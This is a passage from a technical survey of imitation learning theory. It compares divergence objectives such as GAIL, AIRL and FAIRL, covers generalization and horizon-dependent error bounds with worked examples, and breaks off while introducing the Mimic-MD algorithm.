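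A reward derived from a divergence can also push the learner away from the expert. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective* proposes FAIRL, a variant of AIRL for the forward KL divergence, with the reward −u log u. The average of this reward over the learner's visits is exactly −KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π). However, a policy update holds the reward fixed, and near u = 1 this reward falls as u rises. In the one-state problem from the previous section, suppose the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.9 and the learner picks it with probability 0.8. The rewards are −0.13 for action 1 and 0.35 for action 2, so the update favours action 2, which the learner already overuses. The identity for the average reward does not explain why FAIRL nevertheless did about as well as AIRL in the paper's experiments.

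### Covering modes and seeking them

Every divergence in the table has the same minimiser if the learner can represent the expert's policy, but the choice of divergence matters when it cannot. Demonstrations often contain several distinct behaviours, or modes, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

Ke and colleagues study a one-step problem with the same structure as the obstacle example. The expert picks actions a and b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner must choose one of three policies: always pick a, always pick b, or follow a mixture M that picks a and b equally often but sometimes picks c.

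| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| M, with c 20% of the time | 0.223 | infinite | 0.075 |
| M, with c 50% of the time | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| M, with c 80% of the time | 1.609 | infinite | 0.423 |

Forward KL is infinite for any policy that never does something the expert does, so minimising it makes the policy cover all the expert's modes, even if that means picking c. Minimising reverse KL makes the policy settle on one mode, because reverse KL is infinite for any policy that does something the expert never does.

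The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for M when M picks c less than half the time, and lower for "always a" when M picks c more often than that. Every symmetric f-divergence gives a tie at exactly half, because the two comparisons are then the same with the expert and learner swapped. Under "always a", the expert splits its probability over two actions and the learner uses one of them, while under M, the learner splits its probability between the expert's actions and c.

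This helps to reconcile two descriptions of GAIL. Ke and colleagues mostly group it with mode-covering methods, while *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* calls it more mode-seeking than behavioural cloning, which uses forward KL. Both descriptions are right because GAIL lies between mode-covering and mode-seeking methods.

Experiments on simulated robots have not settled whether seeking modes helps. Ke and colleagues found that reverse KL reached higher returns than GAIL on three of six tasks and similar returns on the other three. Both algorithms had stalled at first, so the researchers mixed in the true reward with a weight of 0.2, which makes this a weak test of pure imitation. Their experts also had only one mode. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective* compared cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four tasks with three random seeds each. With four demonstrations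 on Ant, a four-legged robot, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. The paper attributes the gain over cloning to matching the states that the expert visits, and states that its results neither support nor refute the hypothesis about modes.

### Integral probability metrics

The other family of discrepancies does without f. An integral probability metric is the largest difference in average reward that any member of a class R can produce:

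d_R(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max over r in R of E_{ρ_E}[r] − E_{ρ_π}[r].

Up to the scale of the occupancy measures, this is the inner maximum of the imitation game and the objective of apprenticeship learning. Each choice of R gives a different metric:

- All functions with values between −½ and ½ give the total variation distance, which therefore belongs to both families.
- The 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values differ by at most the distance between their inputs, give the Wasserstein distance.
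- The weighted sums of features from apprenticeship learning give the distance between feature expectations. Kernel methods extend this to infinitely many features.
- Neural networks of a given size give what Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, call the neural net distance.

The families behave differently when distributions do not overlap. Suppose the expert always steers at angle 0 and the learner always steers at angle δ. For every nonzero δ, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, the total variation distance is 1 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2. The Wasserstein distance is |δ|, so it falls steadily as the learner approaches the expert.

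### Why an unrestricted discriminator fails on a sample

Finite data create this lack of overlap. N demonstrations of length H contain at most NH different state-action pairs, and a policy that draws continuous actions from a density, such as a Gaussian, has probability zero of producing any of them. An unrestricted discriminator can therefore output 0 on the recorded pairs and 1 everywhere else. Both logarithms in its objective are then zero, so the objective reaches its maximum of zero and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2.

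The argument does not depend on the policy's behavior, so the divergence from the sample is log 2 for a random policy, a good imitator and the expert's own policy. The reward −log D is zero on every pair the learner visits, which gives the policy no learning signal. With AIRL's reward, the same discriminator gives minus infinity on all these pairs. The failure is milder in a tabular problem because the learner can revisit recorded pairs.

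Arora and colleagues prove the corresponding result for generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose two-player game GAIL adopts. A GAN trains one network to produce artificial data, such as images, and another to distinguish it from real data. The result compares a d-dimensional Gaussian, with variance 1/d in each direction, to a sample of m points from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 for any m that is polynomial in d. The Wasserstein distance is this large because, in high dimensions, two random points from this Gaussian lie about 1.41 apart, so almost none of the distribution is close to a sample point.

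When the learner compares finite samples, identical distributions can appear far apart. A model that memorises the sample can also appear to match the true distribution perfectly while remaining far from it. A Wasserstein objective still gives the learner a direction for its updates, but its value on a sample of realistic size is a poor estimate of the true distance.

GAIL works in practice because its discriminator is a network of limited size that takes only a few gradient steps in each round. The discriminator measures something closer to a neural net distance than to the Jensen-Shannon divergence in GAIL's derivation.

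### Generalization bounds for restricted discriminators

A generalization bound limits the difference between a discrepancy measured on samples and its true value. The theorem of Arora and colleagues covers discriminators with p parameters. It assumes that the output changes by at most L times any change in the parameters, and that the objective applies to the output a function with values in [−Δ, Δ] and slope at most L′. If each sample has at least

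m ≥ c · p Δ² log(L L′ p/ε) / ε²

points, for a universal constant c, then the measured and true discrepancies differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−p).

The theorem holds because a limited network class contains few substantially different discriminators. Networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so it is enough to check a finite grid of networks. The grid's size grows exponentially with p. For any one network on the grid, the probability that a sample average differs from the true average by more than ε shrinks exponentially with mε²/Δ². Once m is of order p/ε², up to the logarithmic factor, the sum of these probabilities over the grid is small. The required sample size does not depend directly on the dimension of the data. The theorem excludes the plain logarithm in GAIL's objective, which has no lower bound. Arora and colleagues note that implementations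 often use log(δ + (1 − δ)D) instead, which is never below log δ.

Xu, Li and Yu, in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, obtain a bound for imitation from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Attach a random sign σ_i = ±1 to each sample point z_i. The complexity of the class R is then

Rad(R) = E_σ[max over r in R of (1/m) Σ σ_i r(z_i)].

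If R contains all functions with values between −Δ and Δ and the m sample points are distinct, then for any choice of signs, some function in R equals Δ at the points with a positive sign and −Δ at the others. The empirical Rademacher complexity of R is therefore Δ, however large m is. If R contains only weighted sums of features, with weight and feature vectors of length at most 1, the complexity is at most 1/√m.

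Let π̂ be the learned policy, and let hats on ρ mark distributions estimated from m independent state-action pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

d_R(ρ_E, ρ_π̂) ≤ min over π of d_R(ρ̂_E, ρ̂_π) + 2Rad_E(R) + 2Rad_π̂(R) + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m) + ε̂.

The minimum is the best match that the policy class can achieve on the samples, and ε̂ is how far training falls short of it. The remaining terms account for sampling error in the expert's and the learner's averages. For the linear class with Δ = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two complexity terms add at most 0.04 and the square-root term adds 0.23, while the largest possible distance is 2. With the class of all bounded functions, the complexity terms alone add 4Δ, twice the largest possible distance, so the bound is useless, which is another form of the support problem.

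The independence assumption does not hold for demonstrations, because successive pairs in a trajectory depend on each other. One way to satisfy it is to keep a single pair from each trajectory, choosing the pair at time t with probability (1−γ)γ^t. The kept pairs are independent draws from the discounted occupancy measure, but the sample size m is then only N, the number of trajectories.

Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse the dependence directly. They assume that the expert's state-action process is stationary and that the dependence between pairs k steps apart is at most β₀ exp(−β₁k^α), a condition called exponential β-mixing. Their bound uses the covering number 𝒩(R, η), the smallest number of functions such that every member of R is within η of one of them at every input. For n trajectories of length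 T and rewards of size at most B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

d_R(π_E, π̂) − min over π of d_R(π_E, π) ≤ O( B √(log 𝒩(R, √(ζ/nT)) / (nT/ζ)) + B √(log(1/δ) / (nT/ζ)) ) + ε,

where ε is the training error and ζ = (log(β₀T/δ)/β₁)^(1/α).

ζ is the number of steps after which the dependence between pairs has fallen to δ/T, so nT/ζ acts as the number of independent pairs. With ten trajectories of 1,000 steps, β₀ = α = 1, β₁ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ζ is about 99, and the 10,000 recorded pairs count as about 101 independent ones. Keeping only one pair per trajectory would leave ten. The mixing assumption is better suited to a robot that walks indefinitely than to a task with a fixed start and a definite end.

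These bounds are too loose to predict what large networks do. For a network of width d and depth D, the bound of Chen and colleagues is of order √(d²D/(nT/ζ)), up to logarithms. Their experiments used 500 demonstrations per task and a reward network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, for which d²D is about 3 million. Even if each demonstration supplied 1,000 independent pairs, the square root would be about 2.5. They also froze the first two layers at random values and trained only the last, which leaves 512 features and a bound roughly 80 times smaller, other constants being equal. The full network still performed slightly better, although its training was less stable and took longer.

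### The price of a small reward class

A small discriminator class generalizes well partly because it detects few differences between the learner and the expert. Xu and colleagues describe the extreme case of a class that contains only constant functions. The distance is then always zero, even when the learner's return is as low as the rewards allow.

Neural network discriminators have the same weakness in a less obvious form. Arora and colleagues proved that, for a discriminator with p parameters, a sample of order p/ε² points, up to logarithms, is within about ε of the true distribution in neural net distance. Yet a model that only reproduces those points has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of log 2 from the true distribution. The discriminator can therefore fail to distinguish the expert from a learner with far less variety.

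Xu and colleagues address this by assuming that the true reward r is a weighted sum of members of R plus a constant. Let ‖r‖_R be the smallest sum of absolute weights that produces r. The gap in return is then at most ‖r‖_R/(1−γ) times their bound on d_R. Making every function in R ten times smaller does not improve this guarantee, because d_R and its sampling error shrink by ten while ‖r‖_R grows by ten. Only changing which shapes of function R contains can improve the trade-off between sampling error and ‖r‖_R.

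The true reward r* may not have this form. To find the cost, choose any r that does, and split the gap per step:

E_{ρ_E}[r*] − E_{ρ_π}[r*] = (E_{ρ_E}[r] − E_{ρ_π}[r]) + (E_{ρ_E}[r* − r] − E_{ρ_π}[r* − r]).

If R contains −r whenever it contains r, the first bracket is at most ‖r‖_R · d_R(ρ_E, ρ_π). The second is at most twice the largest difference between r* and r. Since r was arbitrary, the best choice gives

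V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · min over r of { ‖r‖_R · d_R(ρ_E, ρ_π) + 2 max |r* − r| }.

More demonstrations reduce the error in d_R but leave the approximation error unchanged. The minimum also balances approximation error against the size of the weights, because a closer approximation to r* may need larger weights, which magnify any remaining distance.

The obstacle example, with displacement as the only feature, shows that the approximation term can be exact. Let the true reward be −1 for going straight and 0 otherwise. The best approximation in the class is the constant −½, which is off by ½ everywhere. For a robot that always drives straight, d_R is zero, so the bound on its loss per step is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals its actual loss.

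The factor of 2 is loose when the two policies mostly overlap. Multiplying the approximation term by the total variation distance between the occupancy measures gives a tighter bound that still holds. For the robot that picks each direction with probability one third, the distance and the loss are both ⅓. But the learner cannot use the tighter bound as a certificate, because estimating total variation requires the unrestricted discriminator class, which fails on finite samples.

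### LS-IQ's penalty on large rewards

Instead of excluding rewards outright, a method can charge the adversary for large ones. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse a squared penalty over both the expert's and the learner's visits. With equal weights, the adversary maximises

E_{ρ_E}[r] − E_{ρ_π}[r] − (c/2)(E_{ρ_E}[r²] + E_{ρ_π}[r²]),

where c > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The problem separates over state-action pairs, and setting the derivative to zero gives

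r(s, a) = (1/c) · (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π).

This reward lies between −1/c and 1/c. It equals (1 − 2D)/c, where D is the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator. When c = 1, outputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give rewards of −0.8, 0 and 0.8.

Substituting the reward back into the objective gives

(1/(2c)) Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)²/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = (1/c) χ²(ρ_E ‖ (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2),

where χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ (p − q)²/q. The policy therefore minimises a chi-squared divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of the expert and the learner. The mixture includes the expert, so the denominator cannot vanish where the expert goes, and the divergence stays finite. Al-Hafez and colleagues give its range as 0 to ½, but the formula reaches 1 when the two distributions do not overlap.

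The derivation of IQ-Learn, an earlier method, penalises the reward only on the expert's visits. The best reward is then (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(2cρ_E), which can become arbitrarily negative where the learner goes but the expert rarely does. Al-Hafez and colleagues link such unbounded rewards to unstable training, and report that IQ-Learn's implementation already used the mixed penalty for continuous control.

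Completing the square turns the adversary's problem into least-squares regression, with a target of 1/c on expert pairs and −1/c on learner pairs. The penalty also changes the policy's problem, because it depends partly on which pairs the learner visits. For a fixed r, the policy should maximise the expected total of r + (c/2)r², plus any entropy bonus. LS-IQ trains an additional value function to account for the (c/2)r² term.

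Bounding the reward does not fix the support mismatch. On a finite sample, an unrestricted adversary can still assign 1/c to the recorded pairs and −1/c to all others. The divergence is then 1 for every continuous policy, and the reward is the same at every pair the learner visits. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the quadratic penalty limits the size of the reward but does not necessarily make it smooth. LS-IQ still depends on its networks to generalize from recorded pairs to nearby ones.

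The penalty's curvature does have a statistical benefit. An error of size e in the estimated occupancies shifts the best reward in proportion to e, but because the objective is quadratic near its maximum, this shift lowers it only in proportion to e². With N demonstrations, e is typically of order 1/√N, so the loss is of order 1/N. Zhou and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy, and prove a bound of order 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of episodes. The bound holds for stochastic experts and for reward classes of controlled complexity. It applies to the gap in the penalised game with fixed penalty strengths, so it does not give the same rate for the imitation gap under the true reward.

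## From matched state-action distributions to matched returns

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly earns the expert's return under every reward function. If the match is inexact, the possible loss in return grows with the mismatch and the horizon. The loss bound for adversarial imitation is linear in the horizon, while the classical bound for behavioural cloning is quadratic. These bounds are stated in terms of different kinds of error, so the difference in horizon dependence overstates the advantage of adversarial imitation.

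### The cost of an occupancy error

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let both occupancy measures total 1. The imitation gap is then

V(π_E) − V(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) r(s, a).

The sum is largest when the reward is 1 on every pair that the expert visits more often than the learner and 0 on all other pairs. It then equals the total variation distance TV(ρ_E, ρ_π), which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Therefore

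V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ TV(ρ_E, ρ_π) / (1−γ).

In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu and colleagues let rewards range from −R_max to R_max, which adds a factor of 2R_max. With a finite horizon, the same argument applies at each step, so the gap is at most the sum of the H per-step distances, or Hε if they average ε.

In the car example, the expert always steers in the lane, and the learner does so with probability 0.8, 0.64 and 0.592 at the three steps. The distances are 0.2, 0.36 and 0.408, so the bound is 0.968. The actual gap is only 0.46 because the car receives the reward for being in the lane regardless of its action. If it received the reward only for steering in the lane, the gap would be 0.968, so no smaller bound can hold for all rewards.

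GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Pinsker's inequality, TV(p, q)² ≤ KL(p ‖ q)/2, relates to total variation. Let m again be the average of the two occupancy measures. Each measure lies at half the distance TV(ρ_E, ρ_π) from m, so each of the two KL terms is at least TV²/2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of these terms, hence

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ √(2·JS(ρ_π, ρ_E)) / (1−γ).

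In the one-state problem with an expert probability of 0.9 and a learner probability of 0.8, the divergence is 0.00997. The inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.141, while the true distance is 0.1. Because of the square root, halving the bound on the loss requires a quarter of the divergence. Xu and colleagues prove similar bounds, all linear in 1/(1−γ), for the KL divergence in both directions, the chi-squared divergence and the squared Hellinger distance.

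### The cost of an action error

Cloning controls how closely the learner's actions match the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Let d_E and d_π be the two policies' discounted state distributions, and define the action error as

α = E_{s∼d_E}[TV(π_E(· | s), π(· | s))].

For deterministic policies, α is the fraction of the expert's states in which the learner picks a different action. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) traces how this error in actions leads to errors in the state distribution and then in returns.

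The flow equations give a short derivation. If P_π is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under π, then d_π = (1−γ)p₀ + γP_π d_π, and the expert's distribution satisfies the same equation with P_E. Subtracting one from the other gives

d_π − d_E = γP_π(d_π − d_E) + γ(P_π − P_E)d_E.

The first term on the right carries earlier discrepancies forward, and a transition cannot enlarge them. The second term adds the new discrepancy that different actions cause in the expert's states, which is at most γα in total variation. So TV(d_π, d_E) ≤ γ·TV(d_π, d_E) + γα, which rearranges to TV(d_π, d_E) ≤ γα/(1−γ). Adding the action error itself gives TV(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ α/(1−γ), and the occupancy bound then yields

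V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ α / (1−γ)².

With a finite horizon H, a wrong action at step h can reduce the reward at every step from h to H. If α_h is the action error at step h, the total loss is at most Σ (H − h + 1)α_h. If the error is α at every step, this bound is about αH²/2. If the errors only average α, they may all fall on the first step, and the bound becomes αH². This is the behavioral cloning bound that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

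Xu and colleagues state their main results in terms of divergences, for rewards between −R_max and R_max.

| Method | Divergence | Bound on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Average KL between action distributions in the expert's states | 2√2 · R_max · √KL / (1−γ)² |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon between occupancy measures | 2√2 · R_max · √JS / (1−γ) |

The constant in the behavioral cloning bound could be reduced to √2, because the proof uses a version of Pinsker's inequality that is twice as loose as necessary. The bound for restricted discriminators is also linear in the effective horizon.

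### When one mistake is permanent

Suppose the expert stays on a path and earns 1 at every step. A wrong action forfeits that step's reward and leads to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. A learner that picks the wrong action with probability α at each step on the path is still on it after t steps with probability (1 − α)^t. Its expected loss is therefore

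Σ [1 − (1 − α)^t], summed from t = 1 to H.

Rajaraman and colleagues get the same total by summing over the time of the first mistake, and they bound it by a multiple of min{H, αH²}. The table compares this loss at α = 0.0001 with the most a learner can lose when its average occupancy error is 0.0001.

| Horizon H | Loss with action error 0.0001 | Largest loss with occupancy error 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
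| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 1 |

At H = 1,000, the first learner loses about 48 of a possible 1,000 and the second loses at most 0.1, but they are different policies. The first learner's occupancy error at step t is 1 − (1 − α)^t, which averages 0.048 over the episode. Multiplying by 1,000 steps gives back the loss of 48, so the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one for this policy. To bring its occupancy error down to 0.0001, the learner could make only about one mistake per five million steps on the path.

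A small occupancy error is generally a stronger condition than a small action error. By the triangle inequality, the action error is at most twice the occupancy error, but the occupancy error can be 1/(1−γ) times the action error. Xu and colleagues therefore state that their result does not mean that GAIL is better than behavioral cloning overall.

Interaction makes the consequences of a mistake visible. In the 1,000-step example, the learner disagrees with the expert in only 0.01% of the expert's states, but about 5% of its own state-action pairs differ from anything the expert does, so a discriminator that compares whole episodes has a much larger discrepancy to detect. But this doesn't imply that fewer demonstrations are enough. For a target loss of ε in a tabular problem, *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) compares bounds on the number of demonstrations of order |S|H²/ε² for adversarial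 imitation and |S|H²/ε for cloning, up to logarithmic factors.

Quadratic growth can occur without an absorbing state. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem from Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each output from the previous one. If its error rate is 0.0001 given the correct previous output, it can average about 47 mistakes over 1,000 steps when it has to use its own predictions instead.

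Xu and colleagues use a problem with a single decision to test whether the quadratic factor is avoidable. One action leads to a state with reward +1 forever, and the other to a state with reward −1 forever. The expert picks the good action with probability 0.9 and the clone picks it with probability 0.85, so their expected returns differ by 0.1γ/(1−γ). The starting state has weight 1−γ in the expert's discounted state distribution, so the action error is only 0.05(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the gap in returns is 9.9 and the total variation bound is 10.

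This example confirms the quadratic factor for the total variation form of the bound. The KL form gives a bound of about 295 for the same policies, although the best and worst policies in this problem differ by only 198. Xu and colleagues call their theorem tight, but their calculation compares the gap with the KL divergence, while the theorem uses its square root.

### Experiments with longer effective horizons

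Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on three simulated locomotion tasks, with three expert trajectories of 1,000 steps and three random seeds. They measured discounted returns at three discount factors. The table gives each method's average return as a percentage of the expert's.

| Task | Cloning, γ = 0.9 | Cloning, γ = 0.99 | Cloning, γ = 0.999 | GAIL, γ = 0.9 | GAIL, γ = 0.99 | GAIL, γ = 0.999 |
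|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 38 | 27 | 13 | 18 | 49 | 81 |
| Hopper | 99 | 56 | 18 | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Walker2d | 105 | 71 | 32 | 99 | 98 | 92 |

If the expert's return grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), a quadratic gap would make the percentage of return lost grow tenfold from one discount factor to the next, until it nears its ceiling. A linear gap would leave the percentage unchanged. Hopper and Walker2d roughly follow this pattern, but HalfCheetah does not, because cloning already loses 62% at γ = 0.9 and GAIL improves as the horizon grows.

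The experiments also illustrate how much returns depend on reaching a small error. Feature matching too has a guarantee linear in the horizon, yet it earned negative returns on HalfCheetah at all three discount factors.

Reviewers of the paper by Xu and colleagues raised similar concerns. One noted that successful optimisation may matter more in practice than the horizon factor, and criticised the experiments for using few discount factors and similar tasks. Another objected to testing an infinite-horizon theory on finite episodes. At γ = 0.999, about 37% of the total discount weight falls after step 1,000, when these episodes have ended.

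The same mathematics applies to learned simulators. Xu and colleagues treat a simulator as a policy whose "action" is the next state. Training it to predict one step at a time gives an error bound quadratic in 1/(1−γ) for the returns it predicts, and matching the joint distribution of states, actions and next states makes the bound linear. The linear bound holds only for the policy that collected the data. For any other policy, the bound has an additional quadratic term that depends on how much the two policies differ.

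### Matching rewards and matching values

Swamy and colleagues place these comparisons in a common framework based on moments. A moment is the expected value of some function of states and actions, such as a feature or a candidate reward. The learner can also match action values instead of rewards. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

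The performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, writes the gap in terms of values in two ways. One sums over the expert's states and uses the learner's values:

V(π_E) − V(π) = E_{π_E} Σ_t [Q^π(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π} Q^π(s_t, a)].

The other sums over the learner's states and uses the expert's values:

V(π_E) − V(π) = E_π Σ_t [E_{a∼π_E} Q^{π_E}(s_t, a) − Q^{π_E}(s_t, a_t)].

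Each value also depends on the number of steps left. In the car example, the learner deviates from the expert only by coasting in the lane, so both sums multiply the probability of coasting by its cost.

| Step | Coasting probability, expert's states | Cost if the learner continues | Coasting probability, learner's states | Cost if the expert continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1.3 | 0.200 | 1.5 |
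| 2 | 0.200 | 1.0 | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.148 | 0 |

Both sums equal the gap of 0.46. A learner can estimate the sum over the expert's states from demonstrations alone, so matching values on those states is called off-policy. Matching values on the learner's own states is called on-policy and requires the same access to the environment and the expert as DAgger.

In each case, Swamy and colleagues set up the imitation game with the corresponding class of functions, rescaled to a common size, and average the payoff over the steps. Let ε be the error in this game, and let u be the recoverability constant, the largest change in return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards.

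| Moments matched | Example | Upper bound on the gap | Worst case constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | GAIL | order εH | order εH |
| Values, off-policy | Behavioural cloning | order εH² | order εH² |
| Values, on-policy | DAgger | order εuH | order εH |

The horizon factors come from the rescaling. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a rescaled error of ε corresponds to an actual error of at most 2ε per step. Values can be as large as H, so the same rescaled error can correspond to an actual error of 2Hε per step, or 2H²ε over the episode.

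In the off-policy worst case, the learner's only mistake in the expert's states is on the first step, where it steps off a cliff with probability εH. Its error in those states, averaged over H steps, is only ε, but it loses up to H in reward whenever it falls. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, it falls with probability 0.1 and loses about 100 on average. Reward matching also compares the states below the cliff, so this policy's error under reward matching is about 0.1.

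These lower bounds show that a policy with a small game error can lose this much, but not that training will select such a policy. Foster and colleagues later found conditions under which behavioral cloning also avoids the quadratic factor.

### Recoverability

Formally, a problem is u-recoverable if, for every state s, action a and function f in the class of expert values,

|f(s, a) − E_{a′∼π_E} f(s, a′)| < u.

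In the car example, an expert on the verge needs two steps on average to return to the lane, so coasting lowers the true return by less than 2, however long the episode lasts. At the edge of a cliff, a mistake can lose all the reward from the rest of the episode, so u is of order H and the on-policy bound becomes quadratic in H.

The constant u depends on the cost function as well as on the expert. Ross and colleagues point out that if the cost only counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, even if the learner can never return to the expert's states.

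Ross and colleagues had already proved an on-policy bound of this form. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction α of its own states, its return is at most uαH below the expert's. Their proof starts with the expert's policy and hands the learner one more step at a time. Each handover lowers the return by at most u times the probability that the two policies disagree at that step. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, DAgger achieved 86% to 94% of the expert's return at γ = 0.999, as the bound would predict if those tasks are recoverable.

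Access to the expert does not remove the problem when mistakes are permanent. Swamy and colleagues consider an expert that always stays in a good state and a learner that permanently leaves that state with probability α per step. The loss is of order αH² whichever method produced the policy. To keep the loss linear in H, the action error must shrink as 1/H, as in the example that allowed one mistake in five million steps.

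The quadratic effect may not appear in tasks where mistakes reduce the return less. In experiments by Swamy and colleagues on simulated HalfCheetah and Ant tasks, cloning reached 97% and 98% of the expert's return with 25 demonstrations. Their reward-matching algorithm, AdRIL, learned a strong HalfCheetah policy from five demonstrations, far fewer than cloning needed.

The choice of functions matters for on-policy methods too. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone learning from an expert that avoids trees by passing on either side. DAgger fitted the average of the expert's actions, so the drone flew into the first tree. A variant that matched functions rewarding a swerve in either direction flew through the forest.

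### Why a small matching error is hard to reach

All these bounds apply to the true distributions (the population level) and assume that the error is already small. In Swamy and colleagues' analysis, ε includes errors from a limited policy class, incomplete optimisation and imprecise estimates of the expert's moments. Their bounds therefore do not depend on the number of states or give the number of demonstrations needed to reach a particular ε.

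Swamy and colleagues argue that reward matching has a better horizon factor but requires solving a harder optimisation problem. In a tree where each of |A| actions leads to a new state, a deterministic learner that matches rewards has to search over |A|^H complete trajectories, because each action changes which states come later. A learner that matches values on a fixed set of states, one at each level of the tree, considers only |A|·H separate options. With three actions and 20 steps, that is about 3.5 billion trajectories compared with 60 options.

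## How many expert demonstrations are needed when the dynamics are known

The bounds in the previous section assume a small matching error. The number of demonstrations N needed to achieve this error is easiest to study in a tabular problem with known transition probabilities, where N is the only sample size that matters. Unless stated otherwise, the expert is deterministic, but its action in a state may change from step to step. Observing its action in a state at step 3 therefore gives no information about its action there at step 4.

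### Bounding the gap by the estimation error

Let d̂_h(s, a) be the fraction of the N demonstrations that contain the pair (s, a) at step h. The simplest matching method, which Xu and colleagues (2022) call TV-AIL, solves

minimise over π: Σ_h ‖d_h^π − d̂_h‖,

where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute differences over state-action pairs, or twice the total variation distance. The classical analysis, which goes back to Abbeel and Ng and to Syed and Schapire, has two steps.

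The first step reduces the imitation gap to an estimation error. By the occupancy bound from the previous section, the gap is at most half the sum of ‖d_h^E − d_h^π‖ over the steps. By the triangle inequality, each of these distances is at most ‖d_h^E − d̂_h‖ + ‖d̂_h − d_h^π‖. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates in the minimisation, so the learner's total distance from d̂ cannot exceed the expert's. Therefore

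V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ Σ_h ‖d_h^E − d̂_h‖.

The second step bounds the right-hand side. For each state, d̂_h(s) is an average of N independent yes-or-no outcomes, so its expected absolute error is at most √(d_h^E(s)/N). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these errors add up to at most √(|S|/N) over all states. Summing over H steps gives an expected gap of at most H√(|S|/N). This sum is valid even though the steps of one trajectory depend on each other, because expectations add. If the expert is stochastic, its visits can spread over up to |S||A| state-action pairs at each step, so |S||A| replaces |S| in the bound.

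The same argument covers the older methods when each state-action pair has its own feature. Feature matching minimises a Euclidean distance, and the sum of absolute differences is at most √(|S||A|) times that distance, so the resulting bound is of order H√(|S||A|/N). Syed and Schapire's game controls only the largest single difference, so its conversion factor can be as large as |S||A|. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Adversarial Imitation Learning with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) lists a requirement of order |S|H²/ε² demonstrations for both methods, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the target gap.

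None of these bounds is informative when N is below |S|, because they then exceed H. They also grow with the horizon, whereas in practice adversarial methods often do well on long tasks with very few demonstrations.

### The rate for cloning, and why no offline method beats it

Cloning, by contrast, can only err in states that no demonstration visited at that step, because a single visit reveals a deterministic expert's action. If the expert visits a state with probability p, the chance that N demonstrations all miss it and the expert then visits it is p(1 − p)^N, which is at most about 0.37/N. Summing over states gives an action error of at most 0.37|S|/N at each step, and the quadratic bound from the previous section then gives an expected gap of order |S|H²/N. This argument is due to Rajaraman and colleagues. The error falls as 1/N rather than 1/√N because the clone does not have to estimate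 any frequencies.

They also prove that no offline method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their construction has one absorbing bad state and |S| − 1 good states. At each step, the expert's action redraws the state from a fixed distribution that gives |S| − 2 of the good states a probability of 1/(N+1) each and the last good state the rest. Any other action leads to the bad state. N demonstrations miss a given rare state at a given step with probability about 0.37, and a learner that does not know the dynamics can then only guess the expert's action. Each wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the episode, hence the factor H². Querying the expert during N episodes does not help, because those episodes miss the rare states just as often, so DAgger has the same worst-case rate as cloning.

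For a stochastic expert, copying the observed action frequencies has an expected gap of order |S|H² log N/N. A proof through total variation would not reach this rate, because estimates of action frequencies converge only as 1/√N. Rajaraman and colleagues instead couple the expert's and learner's policies so that their expected returns agree on episodes that stay within states seen in the demonstrations. The result bounds the gap averaged over datasets. If the expert tosses a fair coin between rewards of 0 and 1, a clone with 100 demonstrations typically gets the probability wrong by about 0.05. These errors cancel on average, but a learner with a single dataset can still have a gap of that size.

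### Mimic-MD: copying where possible and matching elsewhere

A learner that knows the dynamics can do better in states where it has not seen the expert act. It can work out where each action leads and choose the ones that bring it back to the expert's distribution. Rajaraman and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Mimic-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance. It works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves, D₁ and D₂.
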